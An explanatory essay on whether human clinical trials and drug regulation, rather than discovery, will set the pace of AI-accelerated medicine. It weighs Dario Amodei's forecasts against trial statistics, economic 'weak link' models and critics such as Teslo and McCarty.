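# Clinical Trials and Regulation as a Bottleneck on AI-Accelerated Medicine

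## How drugs are tested, and the argument that testing sets the pace

A new drug reaches patients only after years of trials in human volunteers and a review by a government regulator. Artificial intelligence is speeding up an earlier step, the search for promising drugs. Some scientists and investors therefore argue that trials and regulation will become the bottleneck in medicine, the step that limits the output of the whole process. Improving the other steps would then gain little, and patients might still wait most of a decade for a cure that a laboratory found in a week.

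Much of the debate goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress within five to ten years. Whether that is possible depends largely on why testing takes so long. Biology imposes some of the delay, since nobody can learn in a month whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. Institutions add more through paperwork, slow recruitment and slow decisions. Most drugs that enter trials also fail, usually because they are ineffective or harmful, and faster trials would only reveal this sooner.

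### From laboratory to approval

Most drugs begin with a target, a molecule or mechanism in the body involved in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals for useful effects and toxicity. *Pharmaceutical Drug Lifecycle* (2026), a preprint reviewing the whole process, estimates that about 95% of candidates never reach human trials and that the process takes 10 to 15 years from start to finish.

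Before the first human trial in the United States, the developer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorises trials and later approves drugs. The application contains the animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to answer and rarely put a trial on hold. The wait is short, but preparing the application is itself a burden. In a statement to a Senate committee, *Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD* (2025), the former FDA official urged the agency not to demand more data at each stage than patients' safety requires. He noted that a growing share of research is moving to countries with lighter rules for early trials, such as Australia and China.

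Phase 1 trials test safety and dose, mostly in healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are tested in patients from the start. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to people who have the disease and look for first signs of benefit. These trials are too small to establish whether the drug works, so Phase 3 tests it in more people, which also reveals rarer side effects. The company then submits its results to the regulator.

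| Stage | People, per FDA | Average time, per *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* | Share that passes, per Citeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | None | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| Phase 1 to approval | | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

The pass rates come from Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 programmes (each one drug for one disease) between 2014 and 2023. Of every 1,000 that start Phase 1, about 473 go on to Phase 2, 132 to Phase 3 and 73 to the regulator, and 67 are approved. The approval rate is 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.7% for cancer. The FDA says about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass Phase 3. Multiplying these rates also gives six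 or seven successes per hundred drugs, so the two sources differ mainly on the phase in which drugs fail. Part of the reason may be that, according to Citeline, companies now enrol more patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit, which lets them drop weak drugs sooner.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled published studies going back to 1963 and found that 77% of drug failures in trials had biological causes, such as poor safety or lack of effect. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes, so the true biological share may be higher. Some of its authors work for organisations that oppose animal experiments, and the article argues for alternatives to them. But its overall failure rate, 80 to 91% of drugs entering trials, comes from other people's counts, and Citeline's newer figure is slightly worse.

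The stage lengths in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a 2026 paper on drug economics, are for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020, and are longer than the trials alone would suggest. A typical Phase 1 study lasts several months, according to FDA, but the stage averages 2.3 years. A stage can contain more than one trial, and much time passes between trials. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, put the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to an IQVIA executive's article in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Over the same year, the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to *Global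 R&D Trends 2026* (2026) by the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm.

Regulatory review takes about an eighth of the 10.5 years, and the regulator rejects fewer than one application in ten. Abolishing the review would bring drugs to patients a little over a year sooner. The regulator has more influence earlier, through the evidence it expects companies to collect.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

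In his essay, Amodei assumes that what he calls powerful AI will arrive and asks how fast biology would then advance. He describes a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

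Amodei uses an idea from economics to answer this. The marginal return to labour or land is the extra output that one more worker or acre brings, and it depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, because planes and pilots are complements, meaning that each is useful only with the other. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, to find which of its complements runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

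He names five candidates:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
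- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and ethical limits slow things down, and the legal requirements on clinical trials are one of his examples.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Four of these factors bear on trials. Some outcomes, such as a tumour's return, take time to appear. The best data on how a drug behaves in people come from people, and human metabolism is too complex for anyone to calculate the result beforehand. Amodei cites human constraints specifically for the trial stage, where he thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary time. Physical laws matter least, as none of them fixes the length of a trial. The four factors call for different remedies, since a legislature could reduce delays by relaxing a reporting rule but could not shorten the time a tumour takes to return.

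Amodei bases his forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some arrive long after they were possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. If powerful AI made them ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years' worth would arrive in five to ten years. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", and his forecast for it includes the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

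He calls the tenfold figure a guess. It refers to discoveries, so the forecast holds for patients only if treatments follow quickly.

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, though he is open to the idea of a thousand years' progress in five to ten. These positions are consistent because a million copies of an AI can run many projects in parallel, but they cannot start an experiment that depends on an earlier result until that result is in. He thinks some number of these sequential rounds is unavoidable. In a footnote, he concedes that humanity might double its lifespan within those five to ten years and not yet know it, because the studies would still be running.

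He expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as AI finds ways around them. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace live-animal experiments, or cell models and simulations that predict human responses well enough to make some rounds of trials unnecessary. It might also help to improve the trial system, or to set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Each of these would take time. He says the key question is how quickly and in what order this will all happen, and his forecast of five to ten years is his answer for biology.

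### The argument step by step

Stripped of its illustrations, the bottleneck argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A cure has to go through tests in people before patients can rely on it.
2. Those tests take time and resources that intelligence does not supply.
3. AI speeds up discovery far more than it speeds up testing.
4. Testing therefore sets the pace at which cures arrive.

The record of animal testing strongly supports the first premise. Filipova and colleagues cite an analysis in which animal studies identified only 19% of serious side effects in humans. Better laboratory models could eventually weaken the premise, as Amodei hopes, but they would first have to prove reliable at predicting the results of human trials.

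The second premise is more likely to hold for time than for resources. More intelligence does not create patients with a rare disease, or nurses to look after them. It may well help find those patients and plan the next trial before the last one ends. Applied Clinical Trials describes companies using AI to find patients and exploring its use for this kind of advance planning.

The evidence so far on the third premise is suggestive. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that programmes using AI at small drug companies passed Phase 1 75% of the time, well ahead of comparable programmes without it. In Phase 2, where researchers first look seriously for benefit, the AI programmes did no better than the others. Too few had come through Phase 3 to judge, the group was small, and Roland saw no effect on overall speed. *Big Data and Artificial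 Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern and suggests it may arise because most AI projects target well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Some of the Phase 1 advantage may therefore come from the choice of target.

No drug discovered with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, awaits a decision early in 2027, and people in the industry dispute whether it counts as discovered with AI. The lack of approvals proves little, because at the median pace a drug that entered Phase 1 in 2020 would finish its trials around 2030. The record of current tools also can't settle what Amodei's powerful AI would do.

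Many people argue that testing sets the pace of drug development. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the process to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. He reports that Bruce Booth, a biotech investor and self-described believer in AI for biology, has reached a similar view. The analogy is a good one, but it doesn't separate delay, which is how long one drug takes to pass through testing, from capacity, which is how many drugs can be in testing at once. Opening more booths would clear the queue without shortening each driver's time at the window.

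Amodei accepts much of this argument. He agrees that human trials take time, that intelligence alone cannot remove every limit, and that trials are too slow even for drugs that work very well. But he thinks trials will slow progress less than the argument claims. He expects each drug to take roughly one year from start to finish, compared with the industry's median of ten, partly because he expects drugs with large effects to need shorter trials. He also expects a great many trials to run in parallel. Most of the disagreement over the compressed 21st century is about which of these two timelines will apply to the drugs that AI finds.

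### McCarty's earlier bottleneck

McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, an early response, argued instead that slow laboratory experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biological research, because they limit how many ideas anyone can test. It was published in November 2024 by Asimov Press, a science magazine of which McCarty is a founding editor. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, then stopped falling around 2020. Robots will not easily take over the work. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its experiments.

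He also complains that biology has too little good data. Most methods give a snapshot of a few kinds of molecule at one moment, while a living cell changes constantly. Biologists still cannot predict whether a given plant gene will work inside a common bacterium without trying it. McCarty doubts that even a superintelligent system could do its best work in biology with so little to learn from. He wants faster experiments and better measuring instruments first, and thinks people could develop both without AI, though probably more slowly.

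McCarty explicitly leaves clinical trials aside, so his review doesn't rebut the bottleneck argument, but it does give a reason to doubt the third premise. If laboratory work stays slow, discovery will speed up less than Amodei expects, and the queue for human testing will grow more slowly too. If AI and better tools do speed up laboratory work, trials become the next constraint. McCarty mentions them only in a footnote, where he says that if AI can identify useful drugs, the cost of recruiting patients will be well worth paying. He is probably right, and more money would pay for more trials, but it would do much less to shorten a trial that has to wait three years for its result.

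## Why faster discovery alone gains little

Suppose finding a drug takes four years, testing it in people takes nine, and getting it approved takes one. These numbers are round, but those for trials and review are close to the industry averages. If AI makes discovery *k* times faster and changes nothing else, the total in years is 4/*k* + 9 + 1.

| Case | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total years |
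|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 10.4 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Trials twice as fast, discovery unchanged | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 |

Making discovery ten times faster takes 3.6 years off the wait for a new drug, and making it instant would take off only another five months. Halving the length of trials would save more time than either. Some companies have already saved much of the time that faster discovery can save. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports going from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, according to Santoro (2026) in the online publication ProMarket. The same work traditionally took four to six years.

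The result depends heavily on which stage the count starts from. Insilico's 18 months begin after somebody has picked a target, and for many diseases nobody knows which target to pick. If finding one takes 40 years, the starting total is 50 years, and research ten times faster would cut it to 14. Software that only designs molecules would not achieve that, but Amodei's powerful AI might, since he expects it to speed up basic discoveries too. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for diseases that scientists already understand fairly well. For other diseases, testing becomes the main delay only after AI has greatly shortened the search for a target.

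### Repeated tries

Most drugs fail, so the wait for a cure often includes several trial programmes. When each attempt depends on the results of the last, the trial times add up, and faster discovery barely shortens the total. Three attempts in sequence take 24 years if each programme lasts eight years, or three years if each lasts one, as Amodei expects.

Failed drugs usually drop out before the end of the process, but they still take years. Based on the average stage lengths given earlier, a drug that fails at the end of Phase 2 has already taken about six years. Two such failures followed by a success would take about 22 years, including the final review.

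Companies can avoid some of this wait by running trials in parallel. *Uneven Frontiers* (2026), an essay by Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, calculates that if each of ten independent Phase 2 programmes has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is under 3%. The programmes must be independent because ten drugs based on the same mistaken idea about a disease will probably fail together. Companies that run trials in parallel also cannot use the results of one to design the next. An AI that proposed ten independent ideas at once would shorten the wait considerably, if there were enough patients to test them all.

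Slow trial results also hold back AI. A model that predicts which drugs will work has to learn from trials, and Formation Bio puts the wait for a Phase 2 result at two to four years. If 30% of trials normally succeed, a company would need about six successes in ten trials, or ten in twenty, to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. Most companies would take many years to collect that many results.

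### How many drugs can be tested at once

Long trials delay new drugs but do not limit how many come out each year. If ten times as many entered trials each year and the same share succeeded, ten times as many would come out each year, starting about a decade later. Trial length would postpone Amodei's compressed century without reducing the progress in it. But the trials would need ten times the patients, sites, staff and money.

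Recruiting patients can take years by itself. Generate Biomedicines is running two Phase 3 trials of an antibody for severe asthma, which it says it optimised with AI. Each trial needs 786 people. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028, two years or more later, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

In October 2026 the biotech investor Bruce Booth warned that AI is creating a "drug abundance" that the industry cannot handle. In Pearlman's summary of the reasoning, AI lets small teams design molecules that once required large research departments, but current models work best on well-studied targets, so companies crowd onto the same ones. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects shortages of toxicology testing and manufacturing capacity, competition for trial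 patients, and many near-copies that fail to beat existing treatments. He thinks this will get worse for three to five years before it gets better.

*The Fruits of Genomics*, a 2001 report by the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey, predicted "indigestion" in drug pipelines. Booth's essay draws on its forecast that sequencing the human genome would flood companies with unproven targets and raise failure rates and costs. The industry's productivity did fall for much of the period that followed, although the decline had begun decades earlier.

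Booth mainly worries about the return on investment, and he accepts that patients may gain when the best drug emerges from a crowded field. For patients, the greater harm is probably that these trials displace others. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang counts more than 300 clinical programmes against CD19, a single protein targeted by several kinds of drug. Each takes up patients and staff who might otherwise have taken part in trials of something new. Some of the shortage of patients and staff therefore comes from how companies choose projects, and better choices would ease it without adding trial sites.

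Pearlman, like Booth, argues that more funding does not produce more patients or trial sites. This is true of patients with rare diseases, but less true of sites, since a hospital can usually open a trial unit if someone pays for it. But trials have become much more expensive. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by an investor in young biotech companies, quotes figures from George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron. A trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988, and can now cost $500,000, or 50 times as much.

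### Weak links

Economists who study AI make a general version of this argument and call a bottleneck a "weak link". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

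Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set this out formally. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is below one, even an infinite amount of one input yields only a finite output. With two equally weighted inputs, intelligence *I* and testing *T*, and an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes:

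output = 2*IT* / (*I* + *T*)

If intelligence and testing both start at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence to 10 while testing stays at 1 raises output to about 1.8, and no further increase in intelligence can raise it past 2. Higher intelligence also makes extra testing far more valuable. From that point, doubling intelligence to 20 adds about 5% to output, while doubling testing to 2 adds 83%.

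The ceiling of 2 depends on the elasticity chosen. An elasticity of two thirds would raise it to 4, and one third would lower it to about 1.4. A higher elasticity would mean intelligence can replace more testing, for example by predicting results well enough to make some trials unnecessary. The model describes whole economies, so it can illustrate the bottleneck in medicine but cannot measure it.

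Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had automated no more tasks after 1950. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. The estimate is preliminary and rests partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated when. If medicine follows the same pattern, AI will do the most good by taking over parts of testing.

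It is uncertain whether AI can speed up clinical trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI to help with statistics and with writing FDA submissions. He doubts that it will do much for the harder work of opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with them and enrolling patients.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI developers' dramatic ones to weak links. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Economists and AI developers disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last.

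### More candidates and rising costs

The number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade, while US approvals have stayed near 50 a year, according to Formation Bio. The company has an interest in stressing this because it specialises in trials and argues that lasting profits will go to firms that do. *Formation Bio taps Biogen, Pfizer alum to tackle R&D's 'boring middle'* (Pecci, 2026) presents its growth plans as a bet that AI can ease the clinical bottleneck. The approval count is probably sound, since The Century of Biology also gives a figure of about 50 a year and its author mostly invests in discovery.

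It is unclear whether a bottleneck explains why approvals have lagged behind growth in the drug pipeline. A new candidate needs about ten years to get through trials, so most of today's approvals come from the smaller pipeline of a decade ago. The pipeline also grows when each drug spends longer in it, and IQVIA's figures show development times rising. Many of the extra candidates are near-copies of other drugs. The counts fit the bottleneck argument, but they would look much the same if the newer drugs had not yet reached approval or were not very good.

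In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of more than a hundredfold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. The decline happened even though the tools for finding drugs improved enormously over the same period.

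Eroom's law shows that better discovery tools have not made drugs cheaper overall, but it does not by itself show that trials are the reason. As evidence that they are, The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report prepared for the US health department, in which trials in the three phases made up about 68% of what companies spent on developing a drug. Laboratory and animal research made up about 7%, so making it free would save about one dollar in fourteen. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, who works on trial policy, argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that spending billions of dollars on faster laboratory research will not address the main problem.

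*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by an investor, accepts most of this and still defends spending on discovery. Small companies usually sell their drugs before Phase 3, so they pay only for development through Phase 2, and early research makes up about 30% of that cost. More importantly, discovery determines whether a drug has any chance of working, so finding better drugs would do far more than finding the same drugs faster. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. If AI could double the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, approvals would double with no extra Phase 2 trials, although Phase 3 would have to take twice as many drugs.

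### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

A 2024 analysis for Boston Consulting Group by Jayatunga and colleagues was an early test of whether AI finds better drugs. It followed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules into trials. Santoro reports that 80 to 90% passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. About 40% passed Phase 2, which was roughly normal, though the sample was small. The analysis had no Phase 3 results, so it assumed ordinary success there and estimated that a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%.

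Even that gain would strain trial capacity. If 85% of drugs passed Phase 1, instead of Citeline's 47.3%, and later pass rates stayed the same, about 120 of every 1,000 drugs entering trials would win approval instead of 67. But Phase 2 and Phase 3, which need the most patients, would each have to test 80% more drugs. Later pass rates might also fall, since Phase 1 would screen out fewer weak drugs.

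Several well-known AI programmes have failed since. The AI drug company Recursion shelved three drugs in May 2025 while cutting costs after a merger, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). The company called the decision "data-driven". *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Most drugs fail, so a few failures are weak evidence about AI. But a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, which Primack and Rychlewski covered in September 2026, reviewed the whole field and called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". It found that AI-derived drugs still struggle in Phase 2, as other drugs do.

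Insilico's rentosertib, a pill for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the most encouraging result so far. Generative AI proposed both the drug's target and its molecule. The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients to the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. A trial this small and short cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether patients live longer.

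A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began dosing patients in September 2026. It will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 people at 47 centres in China. Each patient will take part for a year, because doctors need time to see whether the lungs keep getting worse, but the main results are not due until October 2029. Finding and enrolling patients will probably take much of the other two years. Santoro expected the first real evidence on AI drugs by the end of 2026, but the main results for both rentosertib and Generate's asthma antibody are still two or three years away.

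Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill under FDA review, has completed Phase 3. In two trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. The label has no agreed standard, since AI may find the target, design the molecule or only help rank compounds.

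On a strict definition, then, there would still be no approved AI-discovered drug even if zasocitinib were approved early in 2027. Zasocitinib will have gone from compound to FDA decision in about seven years, well under the industry's usual time. It had the advantage of a large effect that doctors could see on the skin within four months.

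## Whether better drugs would make trials short

Amodei expects AI to find many drugs with effects as clear as zasocitinib's. He attributes much of the length of trials to drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work", such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Companies need huge trials to detect such a small benefit, and regulators then struggle to weigh it against the harm. Amodei argues that when a drug works really well, testing and review both go faster, and the whole process can realistically take about a year.

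Amodei said much the same early in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then suggested that they might take a year, the same figure Amodei had given in his essay. Amodei also said he worried that AI would find drugs faster than the approval process could handle them, because officials designed it for drugs that barely work.

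### Effect size and the length of a trial

The statistics support Amodei on this point. Take a trial that gives half its patients a drug and half a placebo, and counts the heart attacks in each group. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of heart attacks on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so an HR of 0.8 means 20% fewer. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when the drug does nothing. The number of heart attacks they must record, in both groups together, is then about:

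events = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard statistical values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A patient-year is one person followed for one year. If 2% of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, the requirements are as follows:

| Reduction in heart attacks | HR | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
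|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 631 | 35,000 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 121 | 7,600 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 38 | 2,700 |

Increasing a drug's effect from 20% to 60% makes the trial about 13 times smaller. A company with 12,000 volunteers would need almost three years to detect the weaker effect and less than three months to detect the stronger one. Alternatively, it could test the stronger drug in 2,700 people for a year, leaving the other volunteers free for other trials.

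The calculation assumes that the drug works from the first day. If it needs a year to take effect, the two groups will have about the same number of heart attacks that year, which will hide some of the benefit. The calculation also leaves out earlier trials, recruitment and regulatory review. These add time, so even a drug as effective as zasocitinib can take about seven years.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

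Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 as an example of fast approval, saying they took nine months and arguably should have taken two. Nine months is roughly the time between Moderna's first injection of a volunteer, in March 2020, and the FDA's emergency authorisation of its vaccine that December. Full approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's, came in August 2021.

Pfizer and BioNTech started their main trial in late July 2020 and had final efficacy results by mid-November. They enrolled about 43,500 people and gave half of them a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Moderna's trial, with about 30,400 people, recorded 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

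Cases accumulated quickly because a new virus was spreading through a population with little immunity, and infections surged in the United States that autumn. People who caught the virus usually fell ill within days. In Pfizer's placebo group, cases occurred at a rate of about 7% a year, several times the rate in the heart attack example. The trial was also very large, and 40,000 people produce as many cases in two months as about 7,000 do in a year.

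The vaccine's strength shortened the trial less than one might expect. For an HR of 0.05, the formula gives only four events, too few for it to be reliable. Pfizer had planned for 164 because nobody knew in advance how well the vaccine would work, and the company had to show that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. A first look at 94 cases on 9 November showed efficacy above 90%. Pfizer then had to wait for safety data, since the FDA wanted two months of observation after the last dose for at least half the participants.

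Governments also ordered doses before the results were in, companies overlapped the phases of testing, and regulators examined data as it arrived. The vaccines show that a new product can go through human testing in under a year, but few diseases produce cases so quickly, and few drugs get that much money and official attention.

### Slow diseases

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, February 2026) argues that Amodei confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company still has to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and satisfy regulators. Teslo compares AI that designs molecules to AI that draws floor plans in London, where planning rules, rather than a shortage of designs, hold up housing.

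Her distinction is correct, but it only partly answers Amodei, whose essay is about the size of a drug's effect. However confident people are beforehand, a trial needs 631 heart attacks among its participants to show that a drug cuts them by 20%, but only 38 to show that a drug cuts them by 60%. Teslo's objection about slow diseases is harder to answer. Every drug has to show a benefit on some endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures, and in many chronic diseases the outcomes that matter take years to appear.

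Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones mainly in women after menopause. Researchers already have a reliable way to predict which osteoporosis drugs will work, which is what AI developers hope to provide. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and a drug that helps the rats usually helps people. She reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

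She blames the trial endpoint, fractures, which are uncommon even among people at high risk and depend on falls as well as bone strength. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 participants, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Investors have mostly stayed away, although the biology is well understood and the disease is common. Cheap older drugs that work fairly well probably deter them too.

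The case shows that predictable success does not make trials short. Romosozumab, a bone-building antibody, suggests that an unusually strong drug may need less time. In the FRAME trial, published in 2016, 7,180 women received romosozumab or a placebo. After one year, 0.5% of those on romosozumab had a new spinal fracture, compared with 1.8% of those on placebo. But in the first year of a second trial, serious heart and circulation problems were more common with romosozumab (2.5%) than with an older drug (1.9%). The FDA did not approve romosozumab until 2019, and required a prominent warning.

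Good existing treatments also make the next trial longer, because doctors usually cannot leave seriously ill patients on a placebo when something better is available. Suppose an older drug has halved the rate of heart attacks from 2% to 1% a year. A trial of a new drug that prevents 60% of the remaining heart attacks would need about 5,400 patient-years to show the benefit, twice as many as a trial showing the same relative improvement over a placebo. If AI produces a series of better drugs, each will be harder to distinguish from the one before it.

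Slow endpoints may also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts early measurements in place of survival for about 92% of blood cancer approvals, but only about half of solid tumour approvals. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. If Teslo is right, AI will bring new drugs first for diseases where trials give quick results, and patients with other diseases will wait longer than average.

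### Ruling out harm

Researchers have to check that a drug is safe, however well it works. Suppose a side effect affects one patient in 1,000. The chance that 3,000 patients take the drug and none has the side effect is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it is rarer than 1 in 1,000.

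This sets a minimum size for the trials. A one-year trial with 2,700 people would be enough to show the benefit of the example drug that prevents 60% of heart attacks, but only half of them would take the drug. Giving the drug to 3,000 people would require 6,000 volunteers split into two equal groups, unless earlier trials had already tested it on some of the 3,000. If the side effect also occurs without the drug, as heart attacks do, researchers need still more people to detect a difference between the groups.

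The 3,000 people can all take the drug at once, so this minimum mostly limits how many drugs companies can test at the same time. Trials also take longer because some harms develop slowly. For long-term medicines, an international guideline used by the FDA recommends that at least 100 patients take the drug for a year, so most of these medicines could not complete testing within a year. Regulators relax such requirements when a disease is deadly and patients have no good alternative, so these minimums depend partly on how much risk people will accept.

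### Ageing

Drugs against ageing would be the hardest to test quickly. Teslo points out that researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show an effect on mortality. This might be true even of a very powerful drug. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing from the day someone starts taking it. After two years, that person's body is one year younger than it would have been. Because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, the person's risk is then only about 8% lower. After eight years it is about 29% lower. A trial would have to record more than 4,000 deaths to detect an 8% difference.

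A drug that reversed ageing would be much easier to test. If it made people's bodies 20 years younger, their risk of death would fall by more than 80%, and a trial in elderly volunteers could detect that fall within a year or so. But no trial could quickly confirm a lifespan of 150, since a volunteer aged 80 would have to live for another 70 years. This is why Amodei admits that humanity might double its lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without knowing it.

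He suggests that the field may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that a drug could not improve without slowing ageing itself. These would let researchers compare drugs in months. But to find out whether a biomarker predicts a longer life, researchers have to measure it and then wait to see who lives longer. If regulators were willing to approve drugs based on the biomarker, a drug that slows ageing would benefit people before anyone had proved that it did.

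### Replacing human tests with simulations

Teslo's remaining objection is about early trials, which show how a drug and a disease behave in people. Most AI models for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, and she argues that they won't be able to predict human results with near certainty without far more human data, which only trials can supply. AI-discovered drugs have succeeded in Phase 2 at about the usual rate, which is consistent with her argument. But early trials can be short (rentosertib's lasted 12 weeks), and an AI could learn a great deal within a few years from many of them run in parallel. The objection therefore applies mainly to the first drugs that powerful AI designs.

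A reader replying on the website of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, wrote that strong enough drugs might make long trials unnecessary, even without the better models and simulations that Amodei hopes for. If patients with a chronic disease took a new drug and were perfectly healthy on every measure a few months later, nobody would need a 15-year study to see that it worked.

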